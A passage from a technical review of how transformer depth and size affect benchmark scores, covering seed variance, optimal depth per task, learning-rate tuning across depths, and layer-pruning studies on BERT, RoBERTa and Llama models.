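The larger model has the higher mean over five runs only if none of its runs fails, because a single failure lowers its mean to 68.2. Studies of model size have used all these summaries. Devlin and colleagues used the mean of five runs in their size experiment and the best of several for BERT-large's GLUE test scores, while Shoeybi and colleagues mostly used the median of five.

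In real results also, the method that looks better can depend on whether we compare best scores or mean scores. Mosbach and colleagues compared their fix with Mixout, an earlier method that randomly restores some pre-trained parameter values during fine-tuning. On RTE, Mixout's best run scored higher (74.4 against 71.1), but its mean was lower (65.3 against 67.3).

A model's best run is a poor basis for comparison unless every model had the same number of runs. Even when no runs fail, the best of five is expected to score about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, which would be about 3 points on RTE with the repaired recipe. Dodge and colleagues' best BERT-large run reached 77.3 on RTE, about 7 points above earlier published results for the same model. On MRPC their best run reached 91.4, beating the published scores of three newer models, XLNet, RoBERTa and ALBERT. But they had picked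 it from 625 runs, and they note that the newer models would probably also improve with more runs. Part of such a gain is luck with the development items. Zhang and colleagues found that the expected score on separate test items eventually fell as they chose from more runs, and they recommend choosing from 5 or 10.

Someone who needs only one working model can reasonably discard failed runs, since a failure is obvious from the training loss. A comparison between sizes is more informative if it reports how often each model fails along with the mean or median of its successful runs. No single average can show both that the larger model in the example above is better when training works and that it fails one time in five.

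### Requirements for a genuine reversal

Before a lower score for a larger model needs another explanation, it should hold up over several seeds. Kirouane and Petrocheilos use a standard formula for how many runs each model needs. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference to detect, the number is about

2 × (3.24 × σ / Δ)²

With a standard deviation of 2.7 points, as on RTE after the repair, a 90% chance of detecting a 3-point difference at the 5% level requires about 17 runs per model. On SST-2, where Dodge and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.3 points, two runs per model would be enough for the same chance of detecting a 1-point difference between the designs on the same items.

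The researchers should also tune the settings for each size separately. The original fine-tuning recipe was stable for BERT-base but unreliable for BERT-large, so using it for both favours the smaller model. Bouthillier and colleagues found that the search for good settings adds about as much variance as the starting values do, so each model should get an equally thorough search. BERT-xlarge's deficit of 19.6 points on RACE was much too large to be chance, but all three sizes shared one pre-training learning rate, so the settings were not tuned separately for each size.

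Finally, the difference should pass a paired test on the items, ideally with each model's results averaged over its seeds. A test on one run of each model can show only that one fine-tuned model outscores another, which may be due to a lucky seed. The threshold should be stricter when researchers compare models on many tasks. If two models are equally good at all nine GLUE tasks, there is about a 20% chance that the smaller one will score higher on at least one by a margin that looks significant at the 5% level.

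## Whether each task has a best number of layers

If a deeper model scores lower than a shallower one on some task, and the difference survives repeated runs and a paired test, one possible explanation is that the task needs only a certain number of layers and extra layers lower the score. Each task would then have its own best depth, perhaps 12 layers for judging film reviews and 24 for reading comprehension.

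To test whether each task has a best number of layers, researchers have trained separate models at different depths. They report that performance peaks at certain depths, but the peaks move when the width, pre-training task or training recipe changes. No study so far has found stable best depths that differ from task to task.

### What "best depth" means

Any best depth depends on what researchers hold fixed while they add layers. Suppose we want to deepen a model shaped like BERT-base from 12 layers to 48. The 12-layer model has a width of 768 and 85 million parameters outside its embedding table.

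- At fixed width, the model grows to 340 million parameters, and each training token costs four times as much compute.
- At fixed parameters, the width has to fall to 384, because the count grows with L × H². The compute per token stays about the same.
- At fixed training compute, we can keep the width of 768 but can train on only a quarter as many tokens.

A peak at fixed width would be the most surprising, since it would mean that extra layers do harm even when they don't reduce the model's width or the amount of text it is trained on. At fixed parameters there has to be a peak somewhere, because one layer is too few for most tasks, while a model with 1,728 layers and 85 million parameters would be only 64 numbers wide. There also has to be a peak at fixed compute, because a deep enough model would be trained on hardly any text. In those two cases, it is more useful to ask whether the best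 depth differs between tasks.

### ALBERT with 1 to 48 layers

ALBERT doesn't quite fit any of these cases because its layers share one set of parameters. Adding layers means applying the same layer more times, which takes more compute but doesn't change the width or the parameter count. Lan and colleagues trained ALBERT at six depths, all with a width of 1,024 and 18 million parameters.

| Layers | SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | MNLI | SST-2 | RACE | Average |
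|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.1 | 50.1 | 66.4 | 80.8 | 40.1 | 52.9 |
| 3 | 79.8 | 64.4 | 77.7 | 86.7 | 54.0 | 71.2 |
| 6 | 86.4 | 73.8 | 81.2 | 88.9 | 60.9 | 77.2 |
| 12 | 89.8 | 80.7 | 83.3 | 91.7 | 66.7 | 81.5 |
| 24 | 90.3 | 81.8 | 83.3 | 91.5 | 68.7 | 82.1 |
| 48 | 90.0 | 81.8 | 83.4 | 91.9 | 66.9 | 81.8 |

(The average also includes the share of exactly correct answers on the two SQuAD tests.) Going from one layer to three raises the average by 18.3 points without adding parameters, but going from 12 to 24 raises it by only 0.6. From 24 to 48 layers, the average falls by 0.3, but the changes differ by task. RACE falls by 1.8 points and SQuAD 1.1 by 0.3, while SST-2 rises by 0.4 and MNLI barely changes. Taken at face value, these scores put the best depth at 24 layers for RACE and at least 48 for SST-2.

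Most of these differences are too small to support that reading. The gain on SST-2 is three or four reviews out of 872. Lan and colleagues also trained the 24-layer model in a second way, and its average was 82.4 instead of 82.1. That difference is as large as the one between the 24-layer and 48-layer models. The 1.8-point fall on RACE is harder to dismiss, because it amounts to nearly 90 of the roughly 4,900 questions in the development set. It would be significant in a paired test unless there were more than 2,000 questions on which one model was right and the other wrong. But the result comes from only one 48-layer model.

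The models of different depths also weren't trained equally. Lan and colleagues initialized each model of three or more layers with the trained parameters of the next shallower one. This didn't raise the 24-layer model's scores, but it helped the 48-layer model converge, so extra depth seems to have made training harder even though it added no parameters.

They also widened a three-layer ALBERT.

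| Width | Parameters | SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | MNLI | SST-2 | RACE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 18M | 79.8 | 64.4 | 77.7 | 86.7 | 54.0 | 71.2 |
| 2,048 | 60M | 83.3 | 69.1 | 79.7 | 88.6 | 58.2 | 74.6 |
| 4,096 | 225M | 85.0 | 71.0 | 80.3 | 90.4 | 60.4 | 76.3 |
| 6,144 | 499M | 84.7 | 67.8 | 78.1 | 89.1 | 56.0 | 74.0 |

All five scores fall at the last step. RACE falls by 4.4 points, which is too much for the choice of test items to explain. The widest model probably trained poorly, as BERT-xlarge did, and by default Lan and colleagues again used one learning rate for every size. Overfitting is unlikely, since they saw no sign of it and all four models had a higher training loss than the best ALBERT models.

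The 12-layer and 24-layer versions of ALBERT-xxlarge, which has a width of 4,096, both averaged 88.7, and they scored 82.5 and 82.3 on RACE. At a width of 1,024, going from 12 to 24 layers had raised the RACE score by 2.0 points. So even if RACE has a best depth for ALBERT models, that depth depends on the model's width. Lan and colleagues concluded that ALBERT models need no more than 12 layers, but this applies only to models that share parameters. In the BERT size experiment, where every layer had its own parameters, going from 12 to 24 layers raised all three task scores.

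### Small models at fixed width

Aßenmacher and colleagues added ordinary, unshared layers to very small models with a width of 128 and pre-trained the models in three ways. The BERT-style models trained on both of BERT's pre-training tasks, the RoBERTa-style models only predicted masked words, and the GPT-2-style models predicted each word from the words before it. The scores are averages over MNLI, QQP and QNLI.

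| Layers | BERT-style | RoBERTa-style | GPT-2-style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65.4 | 60.1 | 61.6 |
| 5 | 68.9 | 64.8 | 62.4 |
| 10 | 72.0 | 67.1 | 62.0 |
| 18 | 74.2 | 67.2 | 61.8 |
| 36 | 75.9 | 73.3 | 61.4 |

The BERT-style model gained 10.5 points from having 18 times as many layers, while the GPT-2-style model gained nothing. Both were tested on the same tasks, so the best number of layers can't depend on the task alone. Aßenmacher and colleagues suspect that GPT-2-style models need more text than theirs had, which was about 1/32 the size of BERT's pre-training corpus. They also used the training settings of the original, much larger models without tuning them.

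The GPT-2-style results also show how easy it is to find a best depth for every task. QQP and SST-2 have their highest scores at 10 layers and QNLI at 18. But MNLI's two sections, which pose the same question about different kinds of text, peak at different depths, one at 5 layers and the other at 10. The QNLI peak of 62.4 is only 0.1 points above the score with two layers. Among the RoBERTa-style models, QNLI fell from 68.5 at 10 layers to 64.3 at 18, so 10 would have looked like the best depth if no deeper model had been tested, but the score then rose to 75.0 at 36 layers.

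*Honey, I Shrunk the Language*, by Deshpande, Pechi and colleagues (2023), shows a clearer peak. They pre-trained RoBERTa-type models on text that used only 21,000 different words, which came from transcripts of adults talking to children. They then fine-tuned the models on GLUE, both in full and with only the items that fit this vocabulary.

| Layers | Parameters | Perplexity | Filtered GLUE | Full GLUE | Filtered GLUE, no pre-training |
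|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7M | 7.60 | 56.0 | 50.9 | 50.5 |
| 2 | 11.5M | 6.07 | 59.4 | 54.3 | 51.2 |
| 4 | 13.1M | 5.28 | 60.7 | 53.9 | 47.2 |
| 8 | 16.2M | 4.80 | 56.3 | 51.7 | 40.2 |

The eight-layer model predicts text best but scores 4.4 points below the four-layer model on filtered GLUE. Each score is a mean over three fine-tuning seeds, but each design was pre-trained only once. A bad pre-training run probably doesn't explain the eight-layer model's lower score, because six other eight-layer models of the same width all scored below the two-layer model. Those six had fewer attention heads or a narrower feed-forward network, and scored between 53.7 and 57.4.

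The last column suggests a different cause. Deshpande and colleagues also fine-tuned models that had no pre-training, and the eight-layer model scored 10 points lower than the one-layer model, a gap that pre-training can't have caused. The deeper models seem to have been harder to fine-tune in five passes through the data, at learning rates that the team chose by task and not by depth. The peak also moves from four layers to two on full GLUE, although the 0.5-point difference may be noise. These scores are averages over tasks, so we can't tell from them whether individual tasks peaked at different depths.

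### Trading width for depth

Adding layers at fixed width also makes a model larger. To separate the two effects, Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, built families of models with equal parameter counts. They kept the width H constant and paid for extra layers by shrinking the feed-forward network. If that network expands each token's list to F numbers, one layer has

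2 × H × F + 4 × H²

parameters. They pre-trained every model on about 131 billion tokens and averaged over five runs. The lowest perplexity came at 5 layers with 41 million parameters, 12 layers with 134 million and 24 layers with 374 million. A single layer was far too few, with a perplexity 1.6 to 2 times that of the best model. Beyond the best depth, perplexity rose slowly.

This decline occurs because each new layer adds 4H² attention parameters that the researchers cannot shrink, so they have to shrink the feed-forward networks instead. A 24-layer model with H = 1,024 and the usual F of 4,096 would have to reduce F to 1,024 to have 48 layers, and to zero to have 72. Petty and colleagues found that perplexity started to get worse once F fell below H, when the network has to squeeze each list into fewer numbers and loses information. The best depths in their families are therefore partly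 a result of which dimension they chose to shrink.

They then fine-tuned the models on four tasks that require compositional generalization, which means understanding new combinations of familiar words and structures. In COGS, for example, a model translates sentences into logical formulas and may have to handle "hedgehog" as the object of a verb after seeing it only as a subject. The results differed by task:

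- On COGS, accuracy stopped rising after about 4 to 6 layers.
- On a version of COGS with simpler formulas, it stopped after 2 to 4 layers.
- On GeoQuery, which turns questions about US geography into database queries, it also stopped after 2 to 4 layers.
- On turning active sentences into passive ones, deeper models did better fairly consistently at the two smaller sizes. At 374 million parameters the scores went up and down, though the deepest models still beat the shallowest.

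The first three depths were about the same at all three model sizes, which makes this the best evidence that tasks differ in how much depth they need. But accuracy leveled off at these depths and dipped only slightly afterwards, if at all, so models with more layers than a task needed lost little or no accuracy. The two versions of COGS cover the same sentences and differ only in the format of the answer, so the format alone can change the depth at which extra layers stop helping. Extra layers helped mainly with new combinations of words, and even the deepest models failed systematically on new sentence structures.

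Petty and colleagues compared models at the points in pre-training where their perplexities were equal, and the deeper ones still generalized better. Lower perplexity therefore did not fully explain the benefit of depth.

In *Scale Efficiently*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger experiment and reached a more favourable view of depth. They pre-trained more than 200 versions of T5, with between 5 million and 30 billion parameters. T5 is a Google model with one stack of layers that reads the input and another that writes the output. They then fine-tuned these models on a mixture of GLUE, SuperGLUE and SQuAD. The table shows some of their results, with the number of layers in each stack.

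| Parameters | Layers | Width | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61M | 6 | 512 | 77.5 | 62.9 | 80.4 | 73.6 |
| 134M | 16 | 512 | 82.6 | 69.5 | 84.1 | 78.7 |
| 164M | 20 | 512 | 83.2 | 69.4 | 85.2 | 79.3 |
| 179M | 22 | 512 | 82.5 | 70.7 | 85.4 | 79.5 |
| 193M | 24 | 512 | 83.1 | 71.1 | 85.5 | 79.9 |
| 223M | 12 | 768 | 82.5 | 69.8 | 85.1 | 79.2 |
| 1.1B | 36 | 1,024 | 87.2 | 79.3 | 89.2 | 85.3 |
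| 2.9B | 24 | 1,024 | 86.5 | 78.0 | 88.7 | 84.4 |
| 11.3B | 24 | 1,024 | 86.9 | 79.2 | 89.5 | 85.2 |

At a width of 512, the average score keeps rising from 6 layers to 24. The GLUE score by itself fluctuates by about 0.7 points between neighbouring depths, which gives an idea of the noise. The 24-layer model of that width also beats the standard 12-layer model on all three benchmarks, with fewer parameters and slightly less compute.

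In the last three rows, a model with 1.1 billion parameters outscores one with 2.9 billion on everything and roughly matches one with 11.3 billion. The two larger models are no wider than the smaller one and have fewer layers. Their extra parameters went into more attention and very large feed-forward networks, with up to 65,536 numbers per token. In another comparison, a 12-layer version of the 11.3-billion-parameter design had better perplexity than a 32-layer version of the 2.9-billion design but scored 3.4 points lower on SuperGLUE.

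Tay and colleagues advise designers to add layers before enlarging a model in any other way, up to about 32 to 36 layers, where the gains in efficiency level off. But Petty and colleagues recommend that models can be shallower than usual, because running time grows roughly in proportion to depth and most of the benefit comes from the first few layers. The two recommendations are compatible, since a deeper model can score higher than a shallower one of the same size without the gain being worth the extra running time.

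Tay and colleagues also compared their 24-layer model with the standard 12-layer one on 12 further tasks, from summarization to detecting toxic comments. The deeper model did better on seven and tied on four. It did worse only on HellaSwag, where a model must pick the most plausible continuation of a passage, and there it scored 0.8 points lower. We would expect a more mixed result if the best depth varied widely between tasks, though all the differences were less than one point.

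### A threshold that depends on width

*Limits to Depth-Efficiencies of Self-Attention* (Levine, Wies and colleagues, 2020) offers a theory of why adding layers stops helping. It measures how strongly a network can relate one half of a text to the other. If the network's output is just one function of the first half multiplied by one function of the second, the halves do not really interact. A richer relationship takes a sum of several such products, and the smallest number needed is called the separation rank.

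In an attention layer, each token's list enters the computation three times, as query, key and value. The amount of mixing can therefore triple with every layer, and after L layers it is of the order of 3^L. But the model has only H numbers per token in which to store the result. The width becomes the bottleneck once 3^L exceeds H, so the threshold is

L = log₃ H

Below the threshold, a shallower network would have to be impractically wide to match a deeper one. Above it, adding layers and adding width have similar effects. The threshold is about 6 layers for BERT-base's width of 768 and 8.6 for a width of 12,288, so making a model 16 times as wide raises it by only two and a half layers.

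Layers beyond this threshold still help, so it is not a best depth. To estimate the best depth in practice, Levine and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 48 layers and fitted a curve to their losses. The curve puts the best depth at 23 layers for 125 million parameters, 42 for 1.3 billion and 80 for 175 billion. The smallest and largest versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, have 12 and 96 layers, so by this estimate the small one was too shallow and the large one too deep. The figure for 175 billion parameters is extrapolated far beyond the networks they trained, and the proof covers a simplified network without layer normalization and other standard parts. Petty and colleagues found a best depth of 12 layers at 134 million parameters, about half of what the curve implies, probably in part because they shrank only the feed-forward network.

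The theory gives a good reason to expect that useful depth grows slowly as models get wider. But its formula doesn't include any property of the task, so it doesn't support the idea that each task has its own best depth.

### Whether deeper models got a fair learning rate

Every comparison of depths assumes that the models were trained about equally well. *Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that they often aren't. With standard settings, the best learning rate and the best size for the starting weights both change with depth, so a learning rate chosen for a shallow model puts deeper ones at a disadvantage.

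Their remedy, CompleteP, scales down what each sublayer adds in a pre-norm model. In their experiments, which take a two-layer model as the starting point, the rule is

x' = x + (2 / L) × F(LN(x))

along with matching changes to the optimizer. A learning rate that they had tuned at two layers then still worked at 128. With 1.5 billion parameters outside the embeddings, CompleteP saved 12% of the training compute for models of the best shape and 34% for models with 179 layers, compared with a method that adjusts the settings only for width. The deeper the model, the more it had suffered from the wrong settings.

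Dey and colleagues then searched again for the best shape at 50 million, 300 million and 1.5 billion parameters, increasing the amount of training text in proportion to the parameter count. Kaplan and colleagues had found that a width of about 100 times the depth worked best. With CompleteP, the best width-to-depth ratio was below about 60, and even a ratio of 10 came close to the optimum. At 1.5 billion parameters, a ratio of 60 means about 33 layers and a ratio of 10 means about 108. So the loss had a very flat minimum, and noise or small changes in the training recipe can easily shift the position of a flat minimum. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) found that somewhat weaker scaling with depth also lets one learning rate work at all depths, so the exact scaling rule may not matter much.

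*The Depth Delusion* (Fahim and Karim, 2026) argues that models have a critical depth beyond which more layers raise the loss. Its most direct evidence comes from models with a width of 512. The main objection to the paper is also about the learning rate.

| Layers | Parameters | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58M | 3.945 |
| 8 | 77M | 3.543 |
| 16 | 102M | 3.435 |
| 24 | 127M | 3.468 |
| 32 | 152M | 3.441 |

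This would be the surprising kind of peak, one at fixed width, but the evidence is weak. The loss rises by 0.033 from 16 to 24 layers, but at 32 layers it is back within 0.006 of its lowest value. If there were a critical depth, the loss should be even higher at 32 layers than at 24. Fahim and Karim used one seed for every model and report a single learning rate for all depths. They estimated their margins of error from fluctuations within a run, which don't measure how much a second run would have differed.

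They also report larger gaps between models with roughly equal parameter counts. At about 7 billion parameters, for example, the loss is 2.298 with 32 layers and 2.417 with 64. Gaps of this size are unlikely to be chance, but a poorly chosen learning rate for the deeper models could produce them. The formula they use to judge existing models too deep also conflicts with their results. It gives a critical depth of about 19 layers for a width of 2,432, yet their best model with 3 billion parameters has that width and 40 layers.

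### Other comparisons from 2026

Three further studies held the parameter count fixed. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared two models of 1.01 billion parameters, one with 36 layers and one with 9 wider layers, and the deeper model was consistently better. It did not establish the depth at which the benefit ends. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) varied depth from 16 to 64 layers, and standard models had the lowest loss at 24 layers with both 374 million and 778 million parameters. Loss at 64 layers was higher than at 24 by 0.076 for the smaller model and 0.035 for the larger, so too much depth raised loss less in the larger model. The best depth also depended on the design. Models that passed each text through their layers twice did best with 24 layers at the smaller size and 48 at the larger.

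*The Recurrent Transformer* (2026) found that standard models of 300 million parameters did about equally well with 12 layers and with 24, and that changing how the layers connect shifted the best balance of depth and width. It also tested six multiple-choice tasks, but most scores were only 6 or 7 points above guessing, and on one task the models did no better than chance. Models this small do too poorly on these tasks for their scores to show which depth is best for each one.

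Chen and Wei show how much the design matters at extreme depths. They changed post-norm so that a sublayer computes

x' = LN(α × x + F(LN(x)))

where α is the number of sublayers. On the direct path, each sublayer now multiplies the gradient by α / √(α² + 1) instead of dividing it by about √2, so over 64 sublayers the gradient loses less than 1% of its size. These models beat pre-norm models at every depth from 64 to 1,024 sublayers (equivalent to 32 to 512 BERT layers), with the largest gains in mathematics and code. If researchers find that a 100-layer model does worse than a 50-layer one, the cause may therefore be a design that trains badly at 100 layers.

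### Evidence for optima that differ by task

To show that tasks have different best depths, researchers would have to find one task on which models do better with, say, 12 layers and another on which they do better with 36, and get the same result when they train the models again. A deeper model scoring lower on one task isn't enough. ALBERT comes closest, with scores falling on RACE and rising on SST-2 between 24 and 48 layers. But the rise on SST-2 amounts to only a few items, too few to be reliable evidence that the extra layers helped.

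Studies of the internals of trained models don't settle the question either. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) concludes from experiments that removed layers that models use depth differently depending on the task. But *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) finds that models use about the same share of their layers for easy and hard tasks.

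A proper test would train models at four or five depths, tune the learning rate separately at each one, repeat the pre-training with several seeds, and compare the results on tasks with thousands of items. None of these studies does all of this. Dey and colleagues dealt with the learning rate but chose the best shapes by loss. Petty and colleagues repeated their runs but found that performance levelled off with depth rather than peaking at separate depths. Tasks quite plausibly differ in how many layers they need before the gains run out. That is a weaker claim than saying each task has a best depth, and it doesn't explain why a larger model would score lower.

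## Why the later layers often add little

When researchers train models at different depths, the gains usually shrink as they add layers. One reason may lie inside the models, where the later layers often contribute much less than the earlier ones. People sometimes conclude that these layers are useless, or even that they hold the model back. But there are three separate claims here:

- Researchers can remove a layer from a trained model with little loss.
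- The layer adds little to what the model computes.
- A shallower model, trained from the start, would score higher.

Only the claim about a shallower model would explain why a larger model scores lower, and it has the least evidence behind it.

### Dropping layers from BERT and RoBERTa

Sajjad, Dalvi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models*, removed the top K layers from pre-trained 12-layer models. They added a new output layer, fine-tuned each shortened model for three passes through the data, and tested it on the development sets of seven GLUE tasks. They left out WNLI because of its faults and CoLA because its scores varied too much between runs. The table shows five of the seven tasks.

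| Model | Layers removed | SST-2 | MNLI | QQP | RTE | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0 | 92.43 | 84.04 | 91.07 | 67.87 | 87.99 |
| BERT | 2 | 92.20 | 83.26 | 90.92 | 62.82 | 86.27 |
| BERT | 4 | 90.60 | 82.51 | 90.63 | 67.87 | 79.41 |
| BERT | 6 | 90.25 | 81.13 | 90.35 | 64.98 | 80.15 |
| RoBERTa | 0 | 92.20 | 86.44 | 90.48 | 68.95 | 88.48 |
| RoBERTa | 2 | 93.46 | 86.53 | 91.02 | 71.84 | 89.71 |
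| RoBERTa | 4 | 93.00 | 86.20 | 91.12 | 70.40 | 87.50 |
| RoBERTa | 6 | 91.97 | 84.44 | 90.91 | 64.62 | 85.78 |

BERT loses only 2.9 points on MNLI and 0.7 on QQP when half its layers are removed. RoBERTa does better on six of the seven tasks without its top two layers, gaining 1.26 points on SST-2 and 2.89 on RTE. In RoBERTa's case, a smaller model seems to beat a larger one.

The gains amount to 11 of 872 film reviews in SST-2 and 8 of 277 questions in RTE. By McNemar's test, the RTE gain would be significant only if the two models' answers differed on 16 questions or fewer, and even two RoBERTa-large runs that differ only in the seed give different answers on about 20. The SST-2 gain would need 31 differences or fewer, which is possible but far from certain. Changes of this size can mean little. BERT's RTE score falls by 14 questions when its top two layers are removed, then returns to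 where it started when the next two are removed as well.

RoBERTa's gain on QQP is only 0.54 points, but it is better evidence because it amounts to about 218 of 40,430 question pairs, too many to be explained by which pairs were chosen. The versions with four and six layers removed also beat the full model, so removing layers probably helped here. But the full model may just have been harder to fine-tune, since Sajjad and colleagues used default settings throughout and noticed that the shortened models trained more stably.

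The largest loss is on MRPC, where BERT scores 8.58 points lower without its top four layers, a difference of 35 out of 408 items. Sajjad and colleagues describe the changes on RTE and MRPC as statistically insignificant, but that can't be right for this drop. The full model got 49 items wrong and the shortened one 84, so their answers differed on at most 133 items. McNemar's statistic is therefore at least 35² / 133 = 9.2, well above the significance threshold of 3.84. An unlucky fine-tuning run could still have contributed, although the six-layer version did almost as badly.

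Removing the bottom layers hurt performance most in every model tested. The number of layers needed also varied by task. BERT could lose seven layers and stay within one point of its full score on QQP, but it could lose only one on QNLI.

### Pruning the deep layers of Llama-2-70B

Much larger models can lose many layers too. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed blocks of consecutive layers from models of 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. To choose a block, they compared the list of numbers for a text's last token as it entered the block and as it left. If the angle between the two lists is θ, the distance is

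d = θ / π

so a block that leaves the direction unchanged has a distance of 0, and one that turns it by a right angle has 0.5. They removed the block of the chosen length with the smallest distance, which was usually late in the model, and joined up the layers on either side. A short round of fine-tuning on ordinary web text then repaired some of the damage at the join.

Llama-2-70B, an 80-layer model from Meta, kept nearly its full score on two question-answering tests until 40 to 50% of its layers were removed. Its accuracy then dropped sharply to the level of guessing. The tests were MMLU, which has four-choice questions on many school and professional subjects, and BoolQ, which has yes/no questions about a passage. On MMLU, the drop came earlier for other models, at about 35% of layers removed for Mistral-7B, 25% for Phi-2 and 20% for the Qwen models.

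But the removed layers had been useful. After the repair, the loss on held-out text rose slowly and steadily with each layer removed. Scores on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HellaSwag began to fall as soon as any layers were gone. Gromov and colleagues suggest that the deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for stored knowledge. A researcher who tested Llama-2-70B only on MMLU would therefore conclude that 30 of its layers were superfluous, even though removing them lowers its GSM8K score.

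Removing layers may change a model in other ways even when its accuracy holds up. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) examined Llama models with attention layers removed and found that how faithfully their explanations reflected their answers rose and fell, not necessarily in line with accuracy.

### Weak late layers in pre-norm models

*The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to pre-norm. Each sublayer in a pre-norm model adds F(LN(x)) to its input x. These additions start out about equally large in every layer, while x keeps growing. If the additions were independent and equally large, then after k of them x would be about √k times as large as a single addition. The tenth would then change x by about a third of its size, and the 160th, the last in an 80-layer model, by only about 8%. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) had already used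 this kind of growth to explain why Llama-2 can lose so many layers.

Sun and colleagues prove that the variance of x grows at least linearly with depth and at most exponentially. In the exponential case, the deepest layers pass on their input almost unchanged. In a 12-layer model with 130 million parameters, they saw the last layer's variance rise to about 175 during training.

The paper's fix, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the output of the normalization in layer ℓ by 1/√ℓ, which halves the input to F in layer 4 and quarters it in layer 16. This held the variance in the 12-layer model to about 25. Perplexity fell from 26.73 to 25.76 in the 12-layer model and from 17.02 to 15.71 in a model with 1 billion parameters. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the final training loss fell from 2.69 to 2.50.

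They also trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in their normalization. In the pre-norm model, removing most layers after the first hardly mattered. In the post-norm model, the early layers were dispensable and the later ones mattered more. They found the post-norm pattern in BERT-large too, when they removed one layer at a time without further fine-tuning.

Their explanation therefore can't account for the results of Sajjad and colleagues, because BERT and RoBERTa are both post-norm. The top layers of those models may be specialized for predicting masked words, as Sajjad and colleagues suspected. Fine-tuning after the removal also gives the remaining layers a chance to compensate, so how removable a layer seems depends on whether researchers fine-tune the model afterward.

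The repair also worked less well in another study. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) trained models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters with and without it. With the repair, the loss improved from 2.18 to 2.16 in the smaller model but worsened from 1.96 to 1.97 in the larger. The larger model's scores rose on artificial reasoning tasks (from 34.8 to 44.4) but fell on mathematics word problems (from 13.8 to 11.0). By their measures, the repaired models also used their late layers less than the ordinary ones did, although the repair was meant to increase that use. The difference in results may be partly because they trained on up to 400 billion tokens, while Sun and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model on 20 billion. Growing variance is a plausible cause of weak late layers, but reducing it does not seem to be enough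 to make them useful.

### The same computation in smaller steps

If extra layers let a model do something new, such as combining intermediate results that a shallower model never reaches, then its later layers should have no counterpart in the shallower model. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested this with two Qwen 2.5 models, one with 28 layers and 1.5 billion parameters and one with 48 layers and 14 billion. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map to predict the numbers the larger model's layer produced from those the smaller model's layer produced for the same text, and measured the error relative to the numbers being predicted.

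Layers in the small model best predicted layers at about the same relative depth in the large model. The larger model seems to spread a similar computation over more layers, each making a smaller change. The comparison covers only one pair of models, though, and the match is approximate, so the larger model may well also compute things that the smaller one doesn't.

Csordás and colleagues also skipped single layers in Llama 3.1 70B as it worked on mathematics problems. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on the computations in later layers, and hardly any on the predictions for later tokens. But the late layers mattered about as much as the early ones for predicting the current token. They appear to refine the probabilities of the next word. That would help explain why pruning steadily raised the loss but left MMLU scores flat, since the loss depends on the exact probabilities,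 while a multiple-choice answer depends only on which option is most probable.

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* quantifies this pattern across the Qwen 2.5 family. One of its measures compares the direction of what each layer adds with the direction of x. Opposite directions mean the layer is erasing something, and similar directions mean it is strengthening what is already there. The effective depth is the layer at which the average switches from erasing to strengthening. The figures below are for HellaSwag questions.

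| Parameters | Layers | Effective depth | Share of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 16 | 61% |
| 7B | 28 | 16 | 61% |
| 14B | 48 | 27 | 58% |
| 32B | 64 | 43 | 69% |

Layer numbering starts at zero, so an effective depth of 16 means 17 layers. The share of layers that are effective stays roughly constant as models get deeper, and further training to write out long chains of reasoning did not increase it. But the number of effective layers still grows with total depth. The 32-billion-parameter model has 16 more of them than the 14-billion one, which does not suggest that extra depth has stopped helping.

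The measure is also rough. Another version, based on the layer where the model's provisional prediction gets reasonably close to its final one, puts the same four models at between 75% and 95%. For one reasoning model with 28 layers, this version gave an effective depth of 24 on competition mathematics and 1 on school mathematics. The paper calls such measures somewhat unstable, so its finding that harder tasks don't use more layers should be treated with some caution.

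### Averaging out errors

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, offer a formula for how much the extra layers help. They took about 200 results from the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind had trained to study scaling, and fitted the loss as a sum of separate terms for width, depth and data:

loss ≈ a / H^0.98 + b / L^1.2 + c / D^0.30 + e

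Here D is the number of training tokens, e is the loss that no model can avoid, and a, b and c are constants. The fit had an average error of 0.4%. The exponent for depth is uncertain by about 0.3 either way, so it is consistent with 1, which would make the depth term inversely proportional to the number of layers.

They think this happens because most layers do similar work and their errors partly cancel. Suppose each of L layers estimates the change the whole network should make, with an independent error of variance σ², and the network in effect averages these estimates. The average then has error variance σ² / L. Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of the error, so the extra loss is proportional to 1/L.

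The main alternative is that the layers follow a smooth path in small steps, the way a computer approximates a curve with short straight lines. More layers would then make the approximation more accurate, and Liu and colleagues calculate that the extra loss should typically fall as 1/L³ once training is complete. They tested both ideas by training small networks of 6 to 48 layers to copy a 128-layer network. The exponent rose as high as 3 when the copied network's layers were all identical, which makes its path smooth, but stayed near 1 when they were independent of each other. In real language models, successive changes to x pointed in almost unrelated directions, which also fits averaging better than a smooth path.

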